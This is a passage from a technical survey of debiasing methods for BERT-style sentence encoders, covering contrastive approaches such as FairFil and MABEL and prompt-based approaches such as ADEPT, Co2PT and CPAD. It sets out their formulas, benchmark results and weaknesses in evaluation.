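After fine-tuning on SST-2, FairFil has a lower average effect size than BERT only because of one test. It cut BERT's one very large effect size, 1.153 for names with mathematics and the arts, to 0.099. On the other five tests, BERT averaged 0.118 and FairFil 0.198. For group words with career and family, the effect size rose from 0.010 with BERT to 0.377 with FairFil.

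He and colleagues rebuilt FairFil without the leakage penalty and obtained a similar average SEAT score for published BERT, 0.188. FairFil's lower SEAT scores therefore seem reproducible, but SEAT has known defects, and the original study used no other bias test.

### MABEL: pairs from entailment data

FairFil changes only the sentence vector, so it is unsuitable for predicting words. MABEL, by He and colleagues, retrains BERT itself and includes masked-word prediction in the training. Unlike FairFil, it takes its sentences from natural language inference datasets, in which people have labelled whether a premise entails a hypothesis.

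The researchers collected about 134,000 entailment pairs with at least one gendered word from SNLI, whose sentences derive from image captions, and MNLI, which covers many genres. A program then swapped the gendered words in both sentences of each pair for their opposite-gender counterparts, which gave two original sentences and two swapped ones.

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A woman is tuning a guitar. | A woman is holding an instrument. |
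| Swapped | A man is tuning a guitar. | A man is holding an instrument. |

The contrastive term pulls each premise toward its own hypothesis and pushes it away from all the other hypotheses in the batch. In the formula as printed, these include the gender-swapped version of the premise's own hypothesis, so training pushes "a woman is tuning a guitar" away from "a man is holding an instrument". This is reasonable for inference, since the first sentence does not entail the second, but it preserves a gender difference instead of removing it.

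The alignment term makes the two genders' similarities agree:

alignment = average of [sim(swapped premise, swapped hypothesis) − sim(original premise, original hypothesis)]².

If the women's sentences have a similarity of 0.8 and the men's 0.9, the penalty is 0.1² = 0.01. The penalty is zero whenever the similarities are equal, even if the women's sentences are far from the men's. MABEL therefore requires a description of an activity to be equally similar to other descriptions whether a man or a woman performs the activity. It does not directly pull counterfactual sentences together, although it is known for doing so.

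The full objective is a weighted sum of the contrastive term (0.95), the alignment term (0.05) and the ordinary masked-word loss (0.1). Training took less than two hours on four graphics cards.

He and colleagues also tried replacing the alignment term with others intended to pull counterfactual sentences together. They froze each resulting encoder and trained a classifier on Bias-in-Bios. BERT's RMS gap was 20.0 points. The original alignment term lowered it to 17.2, and a contrastive version similar to FairFil lowered it to 18.0. Another version, meant to pull counterfactual sentences together without pushing other sentences away, raised the gap to 23.4 and cut accuracy from 79.6% to 75.3%. However, the printed formula for this version subtracts the hypotheses' similarity from the premises', which would push the two hypotheses apart. If the code contained the same error, the result is not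 evidence against pulling counterfactual sentences together without pushing others away.

### What each part of MABEL contributes

The researchers retrained MABEL with each of its terms removed in turn.

| Version | Language modelling score | StereoSet stereotype score | CrowS-Pairs stereotype score | Bias-NLI net neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MABEL | 84.6 | 56.2 | 50.8 | 0.917 |
| No contrastive term | 84.9 | 57.2 | 54.6 | 0.858 |
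| No alignment term | 85.0 | 57.3 | 54.2 | 0.878 |
| No masked-word term | 55.8 | 51.1 | 44.3 | 0.970 |

Without masked-word training, BERT's original word-prediction layer no longer fits the changed encoder, which is the only reason the StereoSet stereotype score is close to the ideal. The sentence vectors still seem usable, since this setup gave the best result on Bias-NLI, which needs no word predictions.

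Removing either the contrastive or the alignment term made every bias score somewhat worse. But the StereoSet score stayed about three points below the original BERT's 60.28, so neither term is responsible for most of the reduction on that test. Masked-word training on swapped text may account for much of it, but this is untested because no experiment used that term alone on the same sentences.

The choice of text affected language modelling more than stereotyping. Replacing entailment pairs with paraphrases, contradictions or copies of single sentences lowered the language modelling score from 84.5 to between 76.9 and 79.3, but raised the StereoSet stereotype score only from 56.2 to about 58. The 21,500 pairs from MNLI gave a better stereotype score (55.7) than the 112,700 from SNLI (58.9), perhaps because SNLI's image captions cover a narrower range of subjects.

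### MABEL's results on bias tests and tasks

The main results average three training runs for both encoders. The two WinoBias rows separate sentences that require world knowledge from those that grammar alone can resolve. The researchers used eight of the general language tasks in GLUE.

| Measure | Ideal | BERT | MABEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet stereotype score | 50 | 60.28 | 56.92 |
| StereoSet language modelling score | 100 | 84.17 | 84.80 |
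| CrowS-Pairs stereotype score | 50 | 57.25 | 50.76 |
| SEAT average effect size | 0 | 0.354 | 0.499 |
| Bias-in-Bios accuracy | 100% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| Bias-in-Bios RMS gap | 0 | 14.4 points | 13.2 points |
| Bias-NLI net neutral | 1 | 0.799 | 0.900 |
| Bias-NLI fraction neutral | 1 | 0.879 | 0.977 |
| WinoBias drop, world knowledge | 0 | 32.8 points | 23.7 points |
| WinoBias drop, grammar | 0 | 12.5 points | 3.4 points |
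| GLUE average | 100 | 81.8 | 82.0 |

The WinoBias results are the strongest evidence that MABEL changes a model's decisions. Coreference accuracy improved on sentences that contradict stereotypes, while performance on a standard coreference test stayed at about 73.5. MABEL was not trained for coreference, and its natural language inference training data contains no obvious shortcut to the task.

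On Bias-in-Bios, the improvement was barely larger than the standard deviation between BERT's runs, which was about one point. MABEL's advantage was clearer with the encoder frozen, when its gap was 15.9 points compared with BERT's 20.0. He et al. suggest that fine-tuning can substantially change an encoder and let it relearn biases.

On SEAT, by contrast, MABEL appears more biased than BERT. The result also varies widely. For group words with mathematics and the arts, the effect size averaged 0.479 with a standard deviation of 0.488. Li and colleagues, who developed a competing prompt-based method, identify SEAT as MABEL's weakness. It was defensible for He and colleagues to leave SEAT out of their main results, but doing so also kept MABEL's worst score out of the comparison. It would be inconsistent to dismiss SEAT here and accept it as proof that FairFil works.

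### Whether entailment data favours MABEL on Bias-NLI

Bias-NLI is an inference test, so a method trained on inference data might score well without being fairer. All the encoders, including plain BERT, are fine-tuned on SNLI before the test, but MABEL's earlier training included many of the same sentences.

To check this, He and colleagues tested SimCSE, which has a similar contrastive objective but no debiasing, after training it on SNLI entailment pairs without swapping. SimCSE scored 0.830 on net neutral and 0.951 on fraction neutral, while versions of MABEL whose training included SNLI entailment pairs scored 0.885 to 0.917 and 0.973 to 0.983. A version of MABEL trained only on MNLI pairs scored 0.915 and 0.927, beating SimCSE on net neutral but not on fraction neutral.

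The share of MABEL's improvement over BERT that comes from entailment training depends on the metric. SimCSE alone achieves roughly three quarters of the improvement on fraction neutral, but only about a third on net neutral, which also reflects the model's confidence. Entailment training therefore seems to explain most of the additional correct answers, while debiasing seems to explain most of the additional confidence in them.

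With frozen encoders, entailment training accounts for a larger share of the improvement. Fraction neutral scores were 0.512 for BERT, 0.792 for SimCSE and 0.837 for MABEL, so SimCSE, the undebiased control, achieved 86% of MABEL's improvement over BERT.

Two other results favour MABEL. A version that used paraphrased questions, which have no inference labels, still scored 0.917 on net neutral. The full method scored 84.5% on ordinary MNLI examples, compared with BERT's 84.3%, so it probably does not just predict "neutral" more often. The Bias-NLI results support a real reduction in bias, but a smaller one than the comparison with BERT suggests.

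### Changing how the loss pulls and pushes

In the standard loss, the pull on a partner depends on how close the other sentences are. *TriCon-Fair* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates this pull from the push on other sentences. It starts with a stereotyped sentence from CrowS-Pairs and uses its less stereotyped counterpart as the partner. A language model then writes another sentence that reinforces a stereotype but changes something important, such as the person's job or ability. One term pulls the partner closer, another pushes the generated sentence away, and a masked-word loss preserves language ability.

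On StereoSet, BERT's gender stereotype score fell from 60.28 to 55.68 and its religion score fell from 59.70 to 57.13, while its race score barely changed, from 57.03 to 56.82. Its language modelling score fell from 84.17 to 82.89. MABEL's gender score was about a point worse at 56.92, but MABEL kept more language ability.

The advantage of separating the forces is uncertain. Replacing the three-sentence loss with an ordinary pairwise one raised the gender score from 55.68 to 57.12 but changed the combined ICAT score only from 72.30 to 72.19. The paper also gives the full method's language modelling score as 84.17 in this comparison but 82.89 in the main results. Even with the forces separated, the pull still fades as partners become more similar. Lyu and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 and a temperature of 0.05, so partners with a similarity of 0.9 contribute a loss of only about 0.0003.

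Kenneweg, Schröder and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word Pairs*, leave other sentences out of the loss and use only the distance between the two vectors of a counterfactual pair. They need a second task to prevent collapse, so they alternate between this loss and masked-word training. They start from 11 pairs of group words and 20,000 news sentences.

They aimed to remove non-linear traces of gender, which SentenceDebias and INLP leave behind. They froze each encoder and trained networks to predict, from its encodings of sentences that mention an occupation, how strongly people associate that occupation with men or women. Comparing each network's error with the error from always predicting the average gives the share of variation in these associations that the network explains.

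| Method | Explained by a linear model | Explained by a non-linear network |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76% | 91% |
| SentenceDebias | 77% | 90% |
| INLP | 20% | 89% |
| Contrastive word pairs | 19% | 19% |

INLP worked against the linear model but not the non-linear network, while contrastive training worked equally well against both. The effect of contrastive training weakened when the encoder was trained on a new task. After training on film reviews, the non-linear network again explained 57%, even though the debiasing loss was applied throughout. Accuracy on three language tasks fell by 1.0 to 1.9 points.

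The low scores might also be due to shrunken vectors. Kenneweg and colleagues note that an encoder can reduce their loss by shrinking all its vectors. Shrunken vectors contain the same information, but a network may need longer to learn from them, and training here lasted at most 50 passes. Rescaling the vectors before the test would show whether the gender information was gone or only harder to learn.

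### Which differences between groups to keep

A loss that makes the embeddings of counterfactual sentences identical erases gender that the writer stated, as SentenceDebias does. A search for support groups for new fathers would then return the same results as a search for groups for new mothers. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Content Conditional Debiasing for Fair Text Embedding*, argue that the embedding of a text about a father raising a child should keep the information that he is a father.

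One proposal is to compare each gendered sentence with a neutral version. The vectors for "he is a teacher" and "she is a teacher" should be equally far from the vector for "they are a teacher". This lets the encoder represent men and women differently without representing a teacher of unspecified gender as either.

A man's sentence and a woman's sentence can be equally distant from the neutral sentence even if only one carries a stereotype. Suppose the neutral sentence is at (0, 0), the man's is at (1, 0) and the woman's is at (0, 1), and the second number represents low pay. Both distances are 1, but only the woman's sentence carries the stereotype. MABEL's alignment term is stricter in one respect because it compares relations to another sentence with relevant content. However, it covers only the sentences in its training pairs.

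Generating the counterfactual sentences is also difficult. Deng and colleagues had chatbots write male, female and neutral versions of news text. One of their examples calls the former Argentine president Néstor Kirchner "her wife and predecessor", which misstates a real person's gender while keeping his name.

*Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification* (Chi, Chang and colleagues, 2022) uses task labels to choose which texts to pull together. Demographic parity requires a classifier to predict "surgeon" at the same rate for men and women. If a larger share of the men than of the women in a dataset are surgeons, even a perfect classifier violates it. Equalised odds instead requires equal error rates for men and women with the same true occupation. The paper's loss pulls together biographies with the same occupation, while a further term pushes apart biographies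 of different people who share both an occupation and a gender. Together, these terms bring male and female surgeons closer without making surgeons resemble nurses.

This approach needs task labels and each person's group label during training, and it inherits any unfairness in the task labels. It is therefore less suitable for a general-purpose encoder, whose developer does not know what decisions it will support.

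In *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, Fan and Yun (2026) found that an encoder-based scorer gave strong essays by English learners lower marks than comparable essays by native speakers. They paired essays that human markers had scored alike, and did not try to erase every feature associated with learners, because grammar is part of writing quality.

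On a scale from 0 to 1, each essay's partner came from the other group and had a score within 0.02 of its own. A contrasting essay differed by more than 0.20. The training loss is

max(0, distance to partner − distance to contrasting essay + 1).

If an essay is at distance 0.9 from its partner and 1.2 from the contrasting essay, the loss is 0.7. The loss reaches zero once the contrasting essay is at least 1 farther away than the partner. Training therefore moves a native speaker's essay and a learner's essay of equal quality closer together and keeps essays of different quality apart. Unlike InfoNCE, this loss compares one partner with one contrasting essay at a time.

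| Training | Gap between groups on strong essays | Agreement with human markers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scorer | 0.103 | 0.728 |
| Contrastive, without matching quality | 0.081 | 0.739 |
| Matched, native speakers' essays as starting point only | 0.081 | 0.741 |
| Matched, starting from both groups | 0.062 | 0.756 |

The matched method reduced the gap by about 40% and agreed better with the markers. Looser matching, within 0.05, left a gap of 0.079, which suggests that match quality matters. The comparison with the unmatched version, which was based on FairFil, does not isolate the effect of matching across groups, because the new method also uses human scores during contrastive training, which could improve any scorer. Pairing equally good essays from the same group would have been a useful control.

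"Equal quality" also depends on the markers. About two thirds of the learners' essays came from a separate collection, and Fan and Yun put both collections' scores on one scale. If markers in either collection were harsher, or penalised learners unfairly, the pairs would be matched on those skewed scores. The trained scorer also gave marks about 0.03 lower overall, so it needs recalibrating before use.

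Even a well-chosen rule for the encoder may not suit the system that uses the encoder. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025) paired encoders of varying bias with six language models, using the encoder to retrieve documents and the language model to answer questions from them. Bias in the answers rose linearly with bias in the encoder, but the encoder that made the answers neutral was usually biased in the opposite direction from the language model, presumably because it had to offset that model's bias. A developer would therefore need to adjust the encoder whenever they changed the language model.

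## Training a prompt while the encoder stays frozen

A prompt is normally a piece of text that accompanies a model's input. A continuous prompt uses vectors instead, which need not correspond to real words. A developer adds these vectors to the encoder's input, or to every layer, and trains them while the encoder's own parameters stay fixed. Deleting the vectors restores the original encoder. One stored encoder can serve many purposes, each with its own small prompt.

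### How a few vectors change the output

In every layer, each token's vector takes in a weighted average of information from all the tokens, with weights that add up to 1. Prompt vectors join this average. If they receive a total weight of *w*, then

new result = (1 − w) × old result + w × average contribution of the prompt vectors.

Suppose one number in the result represents gender, negative for female and positive for male, and its value for "nurse" is −0.5. A prompt vector that contributes a value of 2 with a weight of 0.2 changes this to 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 2 = 0. The same vector would move "engineer" from 0.5 to 0.8, further towards male. Training therefore has to find several vectors and, for each word, give most of the prompt's weight to those that correct it.

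A prompt has far fewer parameters than an encoder. *ADEPT* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) used 40 prompt positions in the larger BERT, which has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector. Each position needs two vectors per layer, one to determine its weight and one to determine its contribution. The prompt therefore has 40 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 1,966,080 parameters, about 0.6% of the encoder's 335 million.

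The savings in computation are more modest. When Xie and Lukasiewicz debiased the smaller BERT, full fine-tuning took about six hours and 19 GB of memory, while prompt tuning and similar methods took four to five hours and 12 to 17 GB. Training a prompt still requires running each sentence through the whole encoder and propagating the error back through it.

### ADEPT: matching distances to stereotype words

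ADEPT debiases an encoder before task-specific training. Yang and colleagues describe it as the first use of prompt tuning for debiasing. However, *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) groups ADEPT with GEEP, a 2021 method that trains new embeddings for occupation names.

The method needs paired group words, stereotype words and ordinary sentences that contain them. For gender, the researchers took 44,683 sentences for each group and 20,710 for the stereotype words from news commentary. Training repeats four steps:

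1. Run the sentences through the encoder with the prompt attached. Average the vectors of all the male words into one vector, the male prototype, and do the same for the female words.
2. Measure the distance from each prototype to every stereotype word, and turn each prototype's distances into a probability distribution that gives nearer words higher probabilities.
3. Calculate how much the two distributions differ.
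4. Adjust the prompt to reduce this difference without moving the encoder's outputs far from the original ones.

For a prototype *a* and a stereotype word *n*, the probability is

p(n | a) = exp(−‖a − n‖² / 2ρ²) / Σ exp(−‖a − m‖² / 2ρ²), summed over all stereotype words *m*.

The constant ρ, which is 15 in ADEPT, controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. The difference between two distributions *P* and *Q* is their Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both with their average *M*:

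JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(n) ln[P(n) / M(n)] + ½ Σ Q(n) ln[Q(n) / M(n)].

Suppose the only stereotype words are "nurse" and "engineer". The female prototype gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the male prototype gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Their average is (0.45, 0.55). The calculation is then

- female: 0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.55) = 0.045
- male: 0.3 ln(0.3 / 0.45) + 0.7 ln(0.7 / 0.55) = 0.047

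The divergence is the mean of the two, about 0.046 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2, about 0.693, for distributions with no overlap. With three religions, the program adds up the divergences of all three pairs.

The full training goal is

L = L(bias) + 7/3 × L(keep),

where L(bias) is the divergence and L(keep) measures how far the encoder's outputs with the prompt have moved from its original outputs. Yang and colleagues first designed L(keep) to preserve the distances between all words in the vocabulary, but they used a cheaper comparison of the outputs to save time.

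This bias term is less destructive than the one in Context-Debias, which can penalise even gender-neutral words. For example, suppose "he" is at (1, 1), "she" at (−1, 1), "nurse" at (0, 1) and "engineer" at (0, 2), where the first coordinate represents gender. Both pronouns have a squared distance of 1 to "nurse" and 2 to "engineer", so ADEPT's divergence is zero and its bias term does not move the words.

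But the divergence depends only on relative distances. Adding the same amount to all of one group's squared distances multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. If an encoder placed every occupation nearer to men than to women by the same margin, ADEPT's bias term would be zero.

### ADEPT's results

The table compares ADEPT with Context-Debias and with full fine-tuning on ADEPT's training objective. The StereoSet scores come from a filtered set of items. The last four rows are GLUE tasks, for which the encoder was fine-tuned with ADEPT's prompt attached but held fixed.

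| Measure | Larger BERT | Context-Debias | ADEPT's goal, full fine-tuning | ADEPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, names, career and family | 0.369 | 0.936 | 0.328 | 0.120 |
| SEAT, group words, mathematics and arts | 0.418 | −0.812 | −0.270 | −0.571 |
| SEAT, group words, science and arts | −0.259 | −0.938 | −0.140 | 0.132 |
| CrowS-Pairs stereotype score | 55.7 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 48.9 |
| StereoSet stereotype score | 58.2 | 51.5 | 57.7 | 55.4 |
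| StereoSet language modelling score | 84.2 | 58.0 | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 92.8 | 92.8 | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 83.1 | 70.3 | 83.6 | 84.6 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 69.3 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| Pronoun resolution (WNLI) | 53.5 | 45.1 | 46.5 | 47.9 |

ADEPT's clearest advantage over Context-Debias is preserving the encoder's language ability. Context-Debias had a StereoSet stereotype score closer to 50, but its language modelling score of 58.0 means it often rated meaningless words as more likely than meaningful ones, so that stereotype score is weak evidence about bias. Full fine-tuning on ADEPT's training goal also preserved language ability, so much of the advantage comes from that goal rather than the prompt.

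The evidence that ADEPT reduces bias is weaker. Its average absolute SEAT effect size fell from 0.349 to 0.274, but full fine-tuning on the same goal lowered it to 0.246. On mathematics and the arts, ADEPT reversed the association and made it stronger. On CrowS-Pairs, ADEPT was three pairs away from an even split of the 262 gender pairs and Context-Debias was six away, a difference too small to rank them.

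The claim that ADEPT improves task performance also rests on small differences. ADEPT gained one correct answer out of 277 on RTE and lost four out of 71 on WNLI. Training the prompt together with the encoder raised the WNLI score to 56.3, which is two more correct answers than plain BERT.

The scores also come from different versions of the prompt. For CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, Yang and colleagues used a prompt trained for 500 steps, because those tests rely on BERT's original word-prediction layer, which might not work well with a larger change to the encoder. For SEAT and GLUE, they used a prompt trained for ten passes over the data. The table therefore doesn't show that any single prompt achieves all of ADEPT's results.

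Context-Debias may have been at a disadvantage as well. The researchers ran it with the settings from its original paper, where it lowered BERT's scores on language tasks by only about one point. They also tried a lower learning rate, but training was still unstable and the SEAT scores got worse.

For religion, the paper gives only plots of word positions, not bias scores. In the original encoder, "terrorist" lies next to words about Islam, and no other stereotype word lies as close to any religion. With ADEPT's prompt, words such as "Torah", "Bible" and "Quran" move closer together, and "terrorist" is no longer clearly closer to one religion than to the others. The plots compress more than a thousand dimensions into two, so they are suggestive at best.

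Training a prompt can greatly strengthen the bias it was meant to reduce. When Xie and Lukasiewicz trained an input-only prompt on text with swapped religions, BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for religion rose from 62.9 to 83.1, or about 21 more stereotyped choices out of 105. They used ordinary masked-word training instead of ADEPT's training objective, so the experiment did not test ADEPT itself.

### Keeping the prompt fixed during later training

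ADEPT freezes the encoder only during debiasing, so the encoder can relearn stereotypes when a developer later fine-tunes it. To address this, *PEFTDebias* (Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal, 2023) trains a prompt on text with swapped demographic terms while BERT is frozen, then freezes the prompt and fine-tunes BERT with the prompt in place. The paper tests adapters and two other parameter-efficient methods in the same way.

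On Bias-in-Bios, the gap between men and women was 13.1 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 12.0 with the prompt, which was the smallest gap of any method. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 81.3% and 81.1%. In hate-speech detection, the prompt roughly halved the difference in false alarms for texts that mention racial groups, from 1.01 to 0.54. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 68.8 to 67.2.

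The prompt was less useful on tasks whose text it had not been trained on. On a second hate-speech dataset, the difference in false alarms stayed at 0.34. On natural language inference, the share of correct "neutral" answers on Bias-NLI rose from 2% to 21%, but most answers were still wrong. The 2% baseline is unusually low. Other studies report 87 to 88% for ordinary BERT, so something in the training setup other than gender bias may be the cause.

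### Co2PT: debiasing during the task

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Co2PT*, avoid relearning by training for the task and debiasing at the same time. They add 20 prompt positions to every layer of the smaller BERT and keep the encoder frozen. They make counterfactual pairs by automatically swapping the group words in the task's own training examples, so the method needs no other text.

The training goal adds a contrastive loss to the ordinary loss for the task:

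L = L(task) + α × L(contrast)

The contrastive loss is L(contrast) = −log [exp(sim(p ⊕ hᵢ, p ⊕ hᵢ′) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(p ⊕ hᵢ, p ⊕ hⱼ′) / τ)], where the sum in the denominator is over all pairs *j* in the batch.

Here hᵢ is the vector of a training example, hᵢ′ is the vector of its swapped copy, *p* is the prompt, ⊕ joins two vectors end to end, and sim is cosine similarity. The researchers set the weight α to 1 and the temperature τ to 0.05.

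Joining the same *p* to every vector makes all examples look more alike. If all the vectors have length 1, a similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.95 and a similarity of 0.1 becomes 0.55, which halves the difference between them. The low temperature compensates by magnifying the differences that remain.

The evaluation uses three extrinsic benchmarks and averages results over three runs. The table includes BERT fine-tuned on swapped task examples, which is the simplest alternative, and a prompt trained without the contrastive term.

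| Measure | Ideal | BERT, fine-tuned | BERT, swapped examples | Prompt only | Co2PT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-STS-B, average difference | 0 | 0.282 | 0.131 | 0.321 | 0.058 |
| Correlation with human ratings | 1 | 0.883 | 0.885 | 0.889 | 0.884 |
| Bias-NLI, net neutral | 1 | 0.824 | 0.873 | 0.741 | 0.877 |
| Bias-NLI, fraction neutral | 1 | 0.868 | 0.942 | 0.812 | 0.965 |
| Accuracy on ordinary inference | 100% | 90.9% | 90.5% | 89.8% | 88.6% |
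| Bias-in-Bios, overall gap | 0 | 2.8 points | 2.8 points | 3.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Bias-in-Bios, RMS gap | 0 | 11.9 points | 11.3 points | 12.9 points | 12.3 points |
| Accuracy on occupations | 100% | 83.0% | 84.1% | 82.0% | 82.4% |

Freezing the encoder does not by itself prevent bias. The prompt trained only for the task produced more bias than ordinary fine-tuning on all three benchmarks. On sentence similarity, bias kept rising as performance improved during training, which suggests that the prompt was learning stereotypes along with the task. Dong and colleagues attribute the bias to imbalances in the training examples.

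Co2PT worked best on sentence similarity. Its ratings for "man" and "woman" differed by more than 0.3 in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the plain prompt. MABEL was almost as good, with an average difference of 0.066.

Fine-tuning on swapped examples nearly matched Co2PT on Bias-NLI and was about two points more accurate at ordinary inference. On Bias-in-Bios, it had a smaller RMS gap and higher accuracy than Co2PT, whose RMS gap was slightly larger than ordinary BERT's.

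### What makes Co2PT work

Dong and colleagues tested variations of the method on sentence similarity.

| Training | Bias-STS-B, average difference |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.321 |
| Prompt with swapped examples, no contrastive term | 0.291 |
| Contrastive term that pairs each sentence with itself | 0.161 |
| Contrastive term with swapped pairs from inference datasets | 0.080 |
| Co2PT | 0.058 |
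| Co2PT, with self-pairs added for sentences without group words | 0.117 |
| Co2PT, with averaged token vectors | 0.390 |

Pairing each sentence with itself, as in SimCSE, accounts for about 60% of the improvement without swapping any group words. Part of Co2PT's effect may therefore have little to do with gender. A system trained to ignore small disturbances could give similar ratings to sentences that differ by one word, whatever the word is.

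The choice of sentence vector matters even more. Co2PT normally uses the vector of BERT's marker token. When it used the average of all token vectors instead, the result was worse than with no debiasing. Many sentence encoders use averages, so developers cannot assume the method will transfer to those encoders.

Dong and colleagues also added Co2PT to three encoders that other methods had already debiased. The average difference fell from 0.332 to 0.088 for Context-Debias and from 0.312 to 0.068 for Auto-Debias, but hardly changed for MABEL, from 0.066 to 0.068. They present this as a way to improve existing debiased encoders. But Co2PT on ordinary BERT scored 0.058, lower than all three, so there was no sign that debiasing the encoder first had helped.

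All three benchmarks concern gender. Dong and colleagues suggest training separate prompts for gender, race and religion and combining them, but they did not test this.

### CPAD: mixing a task prompt with a debiasing prompt

*Mitigate Extrinsic Social Bias in Pre-trained Language Models via Continuous Prompts Adjustment* (Dai, Gu and colleagues, 2024) combines prompts for different kinds of bias. Its three-phase method, CPAD, replaces word lists with labels for the group each training text belongs to.

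In the task phase, CPAD adds a continuous prompt, the words "It is", and a blank to each text. The encoder learns to fill the blank with the right label, such as "happy" or "sad". This phase trains both the encoder and the prompt, so CPAD freezes the encoder only afterwards.

In the debiasing phase, the frozen encoder gives every word in its vocabulary a score for the blank. Averaging these scores over all texts from one group produces that group's prototype. The program then trains a new prompt to make the encoder confuse the groups, using the loss

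max(0, distance to the other group's prototype − distance to own group's prototype + 1).

If a text's scores are at distance 2 from its own group's prototype and 5 from the other group's, the loss is 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. The loss reaches zero once the scores are at least 1 closer to the other group's prototype than to that of the text's own group.

In the final phase, the program mixes the prompts without further training. For race and age, for example,

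final prompt = (1 − α − β) × task prompt + α × race prompt + β × age prompt.

The task prompt leaves a text recognisable as coming from its own group, while the debiasing prompt makes it resemble the other group. Mixing the two prompts might hide which group the text comes from, but because the encoder is non-linear, a mixture halfway between them may not produce an output halfway between theirs. Dai and colleagues found that fairness did not improve smoothly as they increased the debiasing share, and that the model broke down in some cases when the share approached 0.9.

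They tested CPAD with a large version of ALBERT on detecting hate speech, classifying the sentiment of tweets, and predicting people's numeracy from their written answers. The combined gap in the table is the difference between groups in true positive rates plus the difference in true negative rates. The true negative rate is the share of texts without a given label to which the model does not assign that label.

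| Task and group | Accuracy, task prompt only | Accuracy, CPAD | Combined gap, task prompt only | Combined gap, CPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, race | 87.6% | 86.3% | 13.3 points | 10.2 points |
| Sentiment, African American or White-aligned English | 79.8% | 72.6% | 56.0 points | 41.3 points |
| Numeracy, race | 70.7% | 70.9% | 25.7 points | 19.1 points |
| Numeracy, age | 70.7% | 70.9% | 10.0 points | 3.4 points |

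On hate speech, CPAD reduced the gap only by lowering accuracy for the better-served group from 90.7% to 88.7%, while accuracy for the other group stayed at 81.9%. On numeracy, the difference in accuracy between racial groups grew from 8.8 to 11.8 points, even though the combined gap shrank.

The seven-point loss on sentiment is large, but some loss was to be expected. The researchers built the dataset so that 70% of the positive tweets and 30% of the negative ones were in African American English. A classifier could therefore gain accuracy by guessing from dialect, which CPAD is meant to prevent.

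The reported gaps are probably optimistic, because the main comparison uses the best results from four templates. On hate speech, the combined gap ranged from 10.2 to 13.2 points depending on the template, and the least successful template barely reduced it.

CPAD also left much of the group information in place. Comparing the encoder's output with the two prototypes still identified race correctly for 76.7% of the hate-speech texts, down from 77.8%. For numeracy, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 61.2% for race and from 59.4% to 51.2% for age, where 50% is ideal. Choosing the nearer of two prototypes is a linear rule, so a non-linear classifier might recover more group information.

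Group labels worked better than word lists. When CPAD for race used the word lists from Auto-Debias, the combined gap on numeracy fell only from 25.7 to 24.8 points, whereas with labels it fell to 20.8. A likely reason is that few people name their race in answers about numbers.

### Choosing between the three methods

The methods suit developers with different data and different control over the final system.

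| | ADEPT | Co2PT | CPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts trained | Prompt | Prompt and the task's output layer | Encoder and task prompt, then a debiasing prompt for each kind of bias |
| Time of debiasing | Before any task | During task training | After task training |
| Word lists | Group words and stereotype words | Group words | None |
| Other data | Unlabelled sentences | Labelled task examples | Labelled task examples with each text's group |
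| Effect of deleting the debiasing prompt | Restores the original encoder | Restores the original encoder, but loses the task | Restores the biased task model |

Only ADEPT suits someone who publishes an encoder without knowing how it will be used. Co2PT is the simplest option for a developer who already has a task and a good list of group words. CPAD can address bias that no word list captures, such as bias against a dialect, but it requires personal information that many organisations do not have or cannot lawfully collect. Even in the hate-speech experiment, a classifier, not the writers, supplied the race labels. CPAD also assumes that each characteristic has only two groups.

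### Successors since 2025

More recent work has applied trained prompts to models that write text. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) adds a debiasing prefix to Llama-2 and Vicuna. Xie and Lukasiewicz found that prompts reduced gender bias more reliably in GPT-2 than in BERT, but newer results are less encouraging. In *PRIDE* (2025), ten prompt vectors changed three models' average bias scores by at most 9 points and made some individual scores worse. LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weight matrices, reduced the average by nearly 40 points.

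The closest successor for encoders, *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), uses adapters instead of prompts. It trains small adapters to produce two vectors from a pre-trained encoder, one for the task and one for the sensitive characteristic. It adds random noise to the sensitive vector before combining the two, and constrains the vectors to be at right angles so that they carry different information. On three datasets of images and text, this made the characteristic harder to recover and reduced differences between groups in the classifier's decisions, while accuracy stayed competitive. Like CPAD, FairNVT debiases an encoder for a particular task, so it does not replace ADEPT for developers who want a general-purpose encoder.

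## Using prompts to expose bias before removing it

The prompts in ADEPT and Co2PT are meant to weaken an encoder's stereotypes. A prompt can also strengthen them, and some debiasing methods use this as the first of two stages. They look for inputs that make the encoder treat two groups as differently as possible, then train the encoder on those inputs until the difference shrinks. The approach resembles adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. In one line, the aim is to

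choose the parameters θ that minimise max over prompts x of [difference between the groups, given x and θ].

Exposing bias first is useful because most text reveals little about an encoder's stereotypes. Its predictions after "he bought a …" and "she bought a …" may be nearly the same, so training on that pair changes little. RobustDebias therefore picks the hardest sentences from an existing dataset, while the methods below build hard inputs from the encoder's own behaviour.

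### Auto-Debias: searching for revealing words

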